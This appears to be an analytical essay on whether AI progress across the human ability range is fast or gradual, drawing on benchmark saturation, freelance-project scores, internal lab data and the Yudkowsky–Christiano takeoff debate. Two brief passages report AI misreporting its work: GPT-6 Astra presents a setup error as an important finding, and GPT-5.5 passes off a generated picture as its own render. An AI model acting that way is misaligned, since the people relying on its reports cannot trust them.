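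If AI crossed the human range quickly, there would be no orderly sequence of tests from which a choice of benchmarks could make progress look gradual. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an interview with two of its benchmark builders, one mentions tests that take six months of groundwork before the first sample task exists. At 24 units a year, models would cross the whole human range in half that time. One test would show a sudden leap, and then for a while nobody would have a suitable test.

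GPQA Diamond comes close to the ideal fixed test, because its questions date from late 2023. Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Claude 2 (July 2023), 47% for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 49% for GPT-4o (August 2024), 60% for o1-mini (September 2024) and 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025). Three of these five models, released over seven months, scored clearly between the skilled outsiders' 34% and the specialists' 65%. The rise took two years and looks nothing like the fast column, though it was uneven, with little change for six months of 2024 and a quick gain once reasoning models arrived.

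Citing GPQA still involves a selection effect, since people remember the tests that lasted. Greg Burnham, one of Epoch AI's builders, recalls that o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests but not GPQA. A fair sample would include those mathematics tests, which are evidence that models crossed some narrow ranges of ability between one generation and the next, though that still took months.

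A composite index can hide a change in the speed of progress if its makers replace the tests without linking the old scale to the new one. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index links them using models that were scored on both old and new tests. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the speed within two to three months. A 24-fold speed-up would be detectable sooner, but if it began at the bottom of the human range, AI could be well into that range before anyone had tested enough models to be sure of the speed-up.

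### How long benchmarks last

If every test covered an equally wide range of ability, then tests lasting less time would mean that AI progress was speeding up. Many people in the field believe that tests are lasting less time. In the Epoch AI interview, the host says that most tests now last months, and very good ones a year or two. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same worry about cybersecurity tests. The trend is less clear in the record of well-known tests.

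| Benchmark | Published | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (understanding of English) | 2019 | Models passed people | Within 18 months |
| MMLU | 2020 | Best model passed 90% | About 4 years |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | Burnham counts it as used up in winter 2025 | About 2 years |
| HLE | January 2025 | Best model scored 68% on the refined version | 21 months so far |
| MirrorCode (rebuilding existing programs) | April 2026 | Models solved many tasks during development | None, for those tasks |

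After SuperGLUE's release in 2019, models passed the human score on it faster than they later saturated GPQA, although passing the human score is a lower bar than saturation. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025, but the leading score the following January was 38.3%. MirrorCode is the best evidence that benchmarks are being saturated faster. In its tasks, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing the code, and Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guesses that one task that models can do would take an engineer several weeks. A METR employee, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says that the suite seems to have been partly saturated while it was in development.

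When a test stops being useful is also a matter of judgement. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher, says GPQA lasted barely a year, about half of Burnham's figure. The *AI Index Report* says in its highlights that tests stop being useful within months, but a few pages later it says that harder tests often stay useful for a few years.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, attempted a systematic count. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 text benchmarks and calculated

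saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, defined as an index of 0.7 or more. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months.

At first sight, this is strong evidence that newer tests become saturated sooner. If tests became saturated at a constant rate, 42.9% within two years would mean that half of new tests are saturated within 30 months. For the older tests, 54.5% after five years or more would mean that half took at least 53 months.

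The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks without a reasonably current ranking, and most of the rest had to appear in several recent company reports. Old tests on which models reached top scores long ago would often fail these conditions, so the old tests in the sample are the ones that lasted. Second, the index measures only how close the leading models' scores are. On a 400-question test, which the method treats as having 20 questions to limit the effect of test length, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.96, and scores of 20% and 18% give 0.97. A hard new test on which every model does equally badly therefore counts as saturated, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. They also found no statistically significant trend with test age in the raw comparison, and no advantage for tests with secret questions, though only four of the 60 tests had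 them.

Benchmarks could saturate sooner because they have become narrower, even if AI progress kept a steady pace. Hard tasks have become expensive to build. The METR researcher estimates that timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost over a million dollars, whereas GPQA's cost of about a hundred thousand dollars shocked academics in 2024. A builder with a fixed budget will make a smaller or narrower test, which models will saturate sooner.

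Findings about language models, like benchmarks, can go out of date quickly. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study by Owen Queen and James Zou, who checked 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. This is consistent with models changing a lot in a year, but it cannot show whether they change more per year than they used to. METR's time horizons and the linked scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index are better evidence on that question than how long individual tests last.

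### Sudden abilities and smooth averages

An older dispute was about jumps in ability as models grew larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above some size did much better. They called abilities that appeared this way emergent. If new abilities arrive without warning, the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly looks more plausible, because AI might acquire many of them at once.

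*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. They argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a point = p¹⁰

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises only from 0.1% to 3%, and the model seems to have learned nothing. The same amount of improvement, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises the score from 3% to 35%. A score that counted correct digits would rise in a straight line. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact matching could hide small gains in this way. On six of their tasks, small models' predictions of the right answer were improving while their scores stayed near chance.

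Later work found that the scoring rule does not explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of size. They tracked models' performance during training on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when they scored the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. But loss is not a reliable guide to ability either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

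Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found another cause of sudden jumps. As models grew, results on easy questions rose and then fell, while results on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends cancelled out, keeping the average flat until results on easy questions began to improve again and the average rose sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute and rejects both the view that all jumps are illusions and the view that none are. This seems right, since the answer varies from task to task.

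All-or-nothing scoring is still in use. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in the current Artificial Analysis index, gives a model credit for a task only if the model passes every check. If each task had ten independent checks, a model that passed each check 90% of the time would complete about 35% of the tasks, and one that passed each check 99% of the time would complete about 90%. A sudden rise in scores on a test like this may therefore come from a modest gain in reliability.

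Averaging across skills can make sudden progress look gradual. Imagine 48 skills, each of which goes from 0% to 100% overnight, with one such night a month for four years. The average rises by a steady 25 percentage points a year. A smooth benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence that AI acquires each ability slowly, and people who work in one field may have almost no warning before AI becomes good at it.

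Whether the jumps happen together matters most for the fast-crossing argument. If all 48 skills arrived in the same month, the average would rise from 0% to 100% in that month. Averaging can hide a jump in one skill, but not a simultaneous jump in most of them. The early emergence studies also plotted ability against model size or training, not dates. In calendar time, a jump between two model sizes takes as long as developers need to build the larger model.

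## Is progress as gradual on real work?

AI progress on paid and professional work started later than progress on exams, then went faster. In October 2025 the best AI agent matched a professional on 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, matched one on 41.3%. That is hard to call slow, but it took far longer than weeks, and several models came in between. Models still do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest, especially when it requires judgment.

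Work that nobody designed as a test is the best check on selection effects. Clients order floor plans because they need them, whether or not current models can almost draw one. If progress looked gradual only because of how people build benchmarks, it should not look gradual on work like this.

Real work is hard to score because it has no answer key. Someone has to open the files in the right software and decide whether a client or manager would accept them, which is slow and partly a matter of taste. Work inside companies is also mostly secret, and the people who give it to AI choose which tasks to give.

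### Paid freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how far gains on research benchmarks carry over to paid work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the projects cover 23 fields and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours each.

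An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good. One brief asks for a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

The table combines figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with those Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2.

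| Agent | Results published | Projects passed | Failures for each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 8.3% | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 15.8% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 1.4 |

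The last column is the better guide to whether progress sped up. A pass rate usually climbs slowly near zero and quickly in the middle, even when ability grows steadily. Under the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress divides failures per pass by the same factor every month. That ratio fell about sevenfold in the first eight months and nearly fourfold in the next five, which means it halved every 2.8 months at first and every 2.6 months after that. Progress was therefore very fast but fairly steady. At that rate, agents would pass 90% of the projects around September 2027, just under two years after they passed 2.5%.

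Some of the rise came from the test setup rather than the models. For the summer round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Nobody has published how much of the gain came from this setup. The source of the gain would not matter to an employer, but it matters to the reply to the fast-crossing argument, because that reply is about how models improve, and better tools can raise scores without a better model.

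The early scores also depend on very few successful projects. A pass rate of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, so one project more or less changes the rate by a sixth. The final score has a sampling error of about plus or minus six percentage points, which is small compared with the rise.

These percentages measure how often agents meet a single standard that the professionals set in each field. They don't show how long agents take to get from a beginner's level to an expert's in any one field. They also compare agents with a group of specialists. A sound engineer who could do every audio project and nothing else would pass roughly one project in 23, or 4%, if the fields were equally large. By that count, Opus 4.6 already matched one specialist, though few clients would hire anyone to do 4% of a random list of jobs.

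The index also fits badly with METR's time horizons. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours is close to the median length of these projects, yet the model passed only 4% of them. The Center for AI Safety found that pass rates did not fall as projects got longer. Current agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some art and programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. So nobody can calculate a crossing time from task length for a broad mix of remote work, although METR's figures allow this for software.

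Progress on real work can look sudden when it isn't if the scoring is inaccurate. To save money on scoring, the Center built an AI judge and adjusted it so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% given by human graders. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It mostly ranked the models correctly, but its scores showed a more than fivefold jump between generations. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own malformed 3D model. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI agents are still bad at.

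### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to coding agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish this work without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results in the first two rows below. The other two rows are rough calculations from those results using METR's formula. They treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale.

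| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours finished without help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours finished without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length and pushed the 80% point further below the 50% point. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

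For an earlier report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an AI agent classified each piece of work as a success or a failure and sorted it by the time a person would probably need. The analysis left out work whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report did the same, and a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were uncertain but had failed, the 46% would drop to 37%. The AI judge of freelance projects is another reason for caution, because it overrated the newest models in particular. Research code is easier to check than a bathroom render, though, because a judge can often test whether it runs.

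Human help makes a large difference. In the September data, which covered January to July, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The 35% in the table counts only work that needed no intervention, so agents are more useful to researchers than that figure suggests.

Success also varied widely with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. The ratio of successes to failures was about four to one on the checks and one to three on the programming tasks, roughly a twelvefold difference. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, that ratio rose almost threefold in seven months. At that pace, agents would take about a year and a half to do as well on inference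 programming as they do on the checks.

All these figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so an agent that finishes 46% of the delegated tasks of a given length is not doing 46% of a researcher's job. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

### Work that needs judgment

In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own tasks. AI failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI ran a larger trial in the autumn, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The tasks came from its staff's own work, and it judged the models by the standards it applies to its staff.

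Evaluators marked the results against a rubric, a list of what a human employee's work would have to get right. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither of these newer models met the employee standard on any task.

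A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the job is done. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but a manager would have had to find the mistake and order a rerun. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks like picking up a house style from examples. Hong and colleagues also found that models tended to stick with their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work.

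An employer needs every important item in a task to be right, so useful automation can arrive more suddenly than quality improves. If a task has ten independent items, raising the chance of getting each one right from 65% to 82% would raise the share of fully acceptable work from about 1% to 14%. The same effect probably explains part of the steep rise on the Remote Labor Index, where each project also passes or fails as a whole.

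Selection also affected the Epoch AI trial. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the task is sensible if the purpose is to learn what models still can't do, but it makes the finding that "no task met the standard" less surprising.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes both. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

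These failures plausibly occur because reinforcement learning works best on answers that are easy to check, and no program can check whether a research direction is worth a year of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised by the results and thought much more work of this kind was needed.

A score of zero shows a weakness but is little guide to how long it will last. Ren and colleagues found that agents scored near zero on freelance projects in October 2025, and thirteen months later the best agent passed two projects in five. AI systems might improve as quickly at designing useful evaluations, or they might keep failing at it for years. To see a trend before the first success, METR would need to grade the designs on a finer scale than useful or not useful.

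### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the companies' internal data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon METR would be expected to measure, then compares that with the horizon on a company's own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

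He blames benchmark builders' preference for clear-cut tasks that a program can grade. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

His article answers the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and that some real tasks are impossible. Two other objections concern how people delegate and how far the benchmark figures are extrapolated.

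The extrapolation weakens his largest ratios the most. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February. To reach 26.7 hours by 1 September, the horizon would have had to double every month and a half, more than twice as fast as the quickest rate reported for METR's own measurements. At the quickest reported rate, it would have reached about four hours, which is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes but far from 133 times. The index is also a doubtful guide to real work, because two models with nearly the same score on it finished 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks.

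Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the data or tools available. If more than a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's October data, if 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16, and if 25% were, it would be just under an hour. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two to four, but not a factor of 33.

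Researchers' choices about what to delegate could hide progress altogether. If they always handed over tasks on which the agent had an even chance of success, its success rate would stay at 50% however good it became. OpenAI saw delegation shift toward higher-level and longer work during 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a three-hour task in October may be vaguer than one in March. Success rates can also overstate progress, because people learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. A company could settle the question by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

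Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads clearly on both the freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks, so data from OpenAI and Google may well understate what the best models can do. But Anthropic has not released comparable figures, which Naam criticises. A lead of that size would also hardly make up for a factor of 33.

Using a measured starting point and allowing for impossible tasks shrinks the gap to roughly tenfold, which is a little over three doublings, or 12 to 14 months at METR's recent rates. Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents reliably do in a company. His view that progress is slow has weaker support, because the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI grew about as fast as METR's. His case for slow growth depends on the 80% level, where the few minutes of ordinary friction in any task have the largest effect.

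### Level, speed and breadth

The sources agree most on the level of ability models had reached. By late 2026 the strongest models could replace a professional on some complete pieces of work, but not on most. Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the freelance projects, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees. This is much less than one would expect from exam scores, since models outscored specialists on graduate science questions in 2024.

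Where anyone has measured the same kind of work twice, the improvement was large. OpenAI's success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, and the pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. At least four published results on the index lie between the first and the last, so a client who tried every new model would have noticed the improvement. But they would have had about a year to react, rather than the several years the exam record might have led them to expect.

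This weakens the claim that language models spent years at levels comparable to people. They entered the human range on exams by 2020 or 2022, but they were almost useless on complete commissioned projects until late 2025. At the recent pace, they would match professionals on nine in ten of these projects by the autumn of 2027. That would fit within the two years that Yudkowsky's core argument allows, but not within the weeks he originally predicted. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that fails to match a professional may still do better than an amateur, and nobody has tested amateurs on these projects.

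Real work differs most from benchmarks in how broad the progress is. Agents improved at architecture, animation and programming over the same year, which supports the view that many skills rise together. Yet skills within a single research job can be more than a year apart, and two models with equal index scores can differ widely in how much of an employee's work they get right. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are also harder to put into a benchmark, so standard tests may measure the next stretch of progress less well than they measured earlier progress.

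## Does the record refute the argument, or only its application to language models?

The record refutes the claim that any AI which reaches the bottom of the human range will pass the top within weeks. Language models took years, and Yudkowsky has accepted that he was wrong about how long it would take. The record is hardly evidence against the narrower claim that some future kind of AI, built differently from language models, will still cross the range in weeks. But people who retreat to this claim also lose most of the evidence they could offer for it.

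### The 2025 exchange

In the second half of 2025, a user on X wrote that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he wrote that his peers, who had rarely made a clear bet against him, had made one on this subject and lost. He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

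Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, about the time from GPT-3 to the exchange. The crossing is shorter if it began at the later starting point. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in September 2024, so if the Riemann proof of November 2026 counts as Einstein's level, the crossing took 26 to 30 months. That is slightly longer than the two years Yudkowsky allowed in his core argument in 2008.

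However, the late start is hard to reconcile with o1's exam results, which were already at expert level in several subjects. Anyone who calls o1 the first model at the village-idiot level must be judging it by something other than exams, such as common sense or how well it handles long, vaguely described jobs.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the exchange on a discussion forum. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his circle being wrong about AI, and complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Adam Scholl asked him what evidence he meant. Scholl had read the 2008 post as being about how much intelligence is possible in principle, and as a warning that the differences in intelligence we see among people and animals are a poor guide to that. Shlegeris replied that Scholl was right and that he himself had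 been sloppy.

Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He had indeed meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and he had not been talking about the space above Einstein. His concession is therefore about calendar time. By calling both levels apparent, he left open whether the models are as intelligent as they look.

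### The chart gave no speed

Another commenter shared Scholl's reading, having always taken the diagram to be about the vast space above Einstein, and was puzzled that Yudkowsky had conceded anything.

The defence is right that the drawing has no time axis, but Yudkowsky and Alexander both stated speeds elsewhere. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled understanding him to mean that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. In this person's view, many of the forecasts that people around MIRI made at the time depended on that stronger claim. The defence therefore does not help the argument that people built on the drawing.

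Another commenter defended the chart on different grounds, arguing that it correctly predicted that AI systems would be similar in design. The leading models of 2025 had broadly the same architecture and training, and GPT-5 was mostly a tweaked version of the design used in weaker models such as Meta's Llama 4. In this analogy, Llama 4 is the village idiot, GPT-5 is Einstein, and a small model with four billion parameters is the chimpanzee. The commenter thought that Hanson, in 2008, would have expected AI systems to be much more specialised and less alike.

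The commenter also predicted from the chart that the processors, energy, time and code that developers needed for the best models of 2025 should already be enough to train and run a system far more capable than any person, if ordinary human researchers found the right methods. If correct, this would count against the view that further progress will come mainly from buying more processors. Nobody has tested the prediction by holding the resources of 2025 fixed, although developers did learn to train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original took.

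The similarity between models supports the first premise of the fast-crossing argument, that minds across the human range differ little in design. It is also evidence against the second, that a small difference takes little work to cross, because developers needed years and fast-growing budgets to find the tweaks that separate GPT-5 from its predecessors. Similarly, a locksmith may have to try hundreds of keys to find the right one, even if it differs from a wrong one by only half a millimetre.

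### Ten years is short in the long run

One participant would still call the curve nearly vertical even if going from village idiot to Einstein took ten more years, two major theoretical breakthroughs and another collapse in AI funding. Yudkowsky's 7% figure is a milder version of the same defence.

A five-year crossing of the human range is a small part of AI's history in calendar time, but it could be nearly all of that history measured by effort. If spending on AI has doubled every year, the most recent five years account for 31/32 of all the money ever spent, or 97%, although they make up only 7% of the field's history in years.

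The same choice came up in an older argument about Go. A commenter accepted that DeepMind's programs might have improved smoothly between 2014 and 2018 by the company's internal measurements, while everyone outside saw a sudden leap. Those four years were 7.4% of the 54 years that people had worked on computer Go. He concluded that, after the fact, someone can always find a measure and a period over which progress looks like a straight line. That is a fair warning to people who argue for gradual progress, but it applies equally to their opponents, who can always pick a period long enough to make a rise look sudden.

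Speed mattered because people need time to test nearly human systems before much stronger ones arrive, so a better unit is the time one round of testing takes. Testing a model, publishing the results and changing the next model takes months, which allows several rounds in five years but none in a few weeks. For this purpose ten years is a long time, even though it is short compared with the history of the species.

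The point about historical scale is stronger if it covers only the most recent period. In 2025, one commenter thought it was too soon to call the chart a mistake. He argued that the best available model barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems based on language models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Einstein's level, he thought, might follow within a couple of years. The Riemann proof came 23 months after December 2024, so a count from that month fits Yudkowsky's two years. But "barely reasoned" understates the ability of earlier models such as GPT-4, and counting from the first model to impress a particular observer will nearly always make the crossing seem short.

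### The world economy has not taken off

Scholl also questioned whether there was any evidence yet to inform the debate about speed. He used a definition from Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had argued against Yudkowsky for gradual progress. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at the more usual rate of 3% it takes 23 years. World output had not doubled at either of Christiano's speeds, and Scholl could see no effect of AI on it. Takeoff in this sense had not begun, so nobody could yet have observed that it was slow.

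This is correct about economic output, but the fast-crossing argument was about ability. The cow in Alexander's story shows its ability by proving a theorem and starting to build in space, not by raising economic growth. AI could go from the village idiot to Einstein with little effect on the economy, because companies are slow to reorganise their work or because AI is still bad at some necessary part of most jobs. The record can therefore show that ability rose gradually while leaving open how the economy will respond.

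The economic definition is also a problem for Christiano's view. He expected AI that could raise growth to, say, 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%, so the most powerful systems would appear in a world that AI had already transformed. Someone in the thread replied that the world has not been transformed yet. If the takeoff is already under way, or will come within a few years, it looks like the kind Christiano would call fast.

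Christiano had not ruled out a fast takeoff. In an earlier discussion, he put about 30% on world output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps 10% to 20% on the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined. In 2025, someone who reread parts of their debate judged that Christiano had done mildly better, because he had predicted more investment and revenue before general AI arrived and smoother gains in programming. The same reader judged that Yudkowsky had won the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, presumably the one he claimed to have won, but noted that Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

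AI could therefore take years to cross the human range in ability and still change the economy suddenly. If AI becomes useful to most businesses only once it can do whole jobs without help, growth could jump after six or more years of steadily rising exam scores. People would have had those years to test the models, but little experience of their economic effects.

### A different kind of mind

The most serious defence is that language models are not the kind of mind the argument was about. Thane Ruthenis, who had published a sceptical forecast of AI progress, *A Bear Case*, in March 2025, gave the fullest version of this defence in the exchange. He argued that people who treat the chart as disproved must assume that current models really are at the level of a dull human and are now slowly approaching that of a brilliant one. If the models' inner workings are of a different kind from human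 thought, their slow progress is weak evidence about how fast a truly general AI would improve. He still expected roughly what the chart depicts once such an AI exists.

The logic is sound. One student may pass an exam by memorising thousands of old papers and another by understanding the subject. Their marks can be equal this year, but the second may improve much faster next year, when the syllabus changes. An examiner cannot tell from this year's marks alone which student understands the subject.

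Another commenter asked Yudkowsky why "village idiot" was a sensible label for current systems. Humans were dangerous to other species because of whatever allowed them to invent and build things that change the world, and good exam results do not establish that a model has the same thing. Someone else proposed the more practical test of whether AI could fully replace the worst members of a profession. In 2025 this person thought it could in therapy and tutoring but not in many other jobs, because models were not reliable enough and could not work alone for long periods. By that standard, AI had not reached the bottom of the human range in most professions, and the crossing shown in the chart had not started.

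The 2026 results on freelance projects and in mathematics make this position harder to hold, though models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees and robots failed at most household tasks. If the bottom of the range means doing everything an ordinary person can do, then AI has reached the top in mathematics before reaching the bottom overall, and a chart with a single line from mouse to Einstein cannot represent such a system.

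Some people in these discussions therefore reject the single line. One person replied that it may still describe the overall trend. They expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought this was fast enough to make the uneven period look unimportant on the chart. That forecast is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up most of the argument about time, since even four years is roughly fifty times as long as Alexander's month.

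The original argument also made no exception for systems like these, since its premises concerned minds in general. Before 2020, few of its defenders warned that the first widely capable systems would be exempt. Even so, the exemption was not wholly invented after the fact. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) already treated such systems as possibly different from the kind of mind that matters most. Ngo asked whether GPT-3, with its "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities, was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky still called it some evidence for the view he associated with "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and he thought this view was close to Christiano's.

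### Why progress was gradual

Whether the restated argument is plausible depends on why language models progressed slowly. If the cause is specific to them, it might not slow another kind of AI. Participants offered four explanations, which lead to different expectations about future progress.

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and Ruthenis thinks this is why they rose quickly to something like human level and then slowed down. Developers can copy the internet to get a dataset for imitating ordinary people, but a dataset for imitating brilliant people is much harder to assemble because there is so little of their work and it rarely records how they thought. He adds that reinforcement learning, which developers use to go further, uses computing power less efficiently and produces less broadly applicable skills. He believes Yudkowsky holds roughly the same view.

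On this account, a fast crossing happened during training. Each model starts from random numbers, which produce gibberish, and reaches its first human-like abilities within months. After that, each advance has needed new research by people. The old scenario assumed that a single process would take an AI from nothing through the human range and far beyond without stopping. Something like this has happened in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

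A model that learns to imitate people can still outperform them. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asks whether models that learned to predict people will stop at human performance or shoot ahead, for instance by writing more persuasively than any person or seeing things in photographs that people cannot. For example, suppose that 60% of people answer each question in a quiz correctly. A model that reproduces people's answers in their natural proportions will score 60%. A model that has learned the same proportions but always gives the most common answer will score 100%, which hardly any person could do.

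This method fails on questions where most people make the same mistake, and on questions that nobody has answered. A commenter made the related point that a model imitating one person is limited to what that person might say, even though it has learned from millions of people. It would be surprising if no prompt or further training could ever get it to bring together more knowledge than one person has.

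Greenblatt disputed that progress had slowed. METR's time horizon grew as smoothly after GPT-4 as it did while developers were rapidly enlarging their models, and if anything faster. Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong measure, because his own comparison was between the climb within one training run and the years of research that followed. Both can be right, because they are describing different periods. But if the imitation account predicts slow progress beyond human level, the last year of progress in mathematics counts against it. The account fits better with the models' weakness at work that needs judgment, where no program can check the answers.

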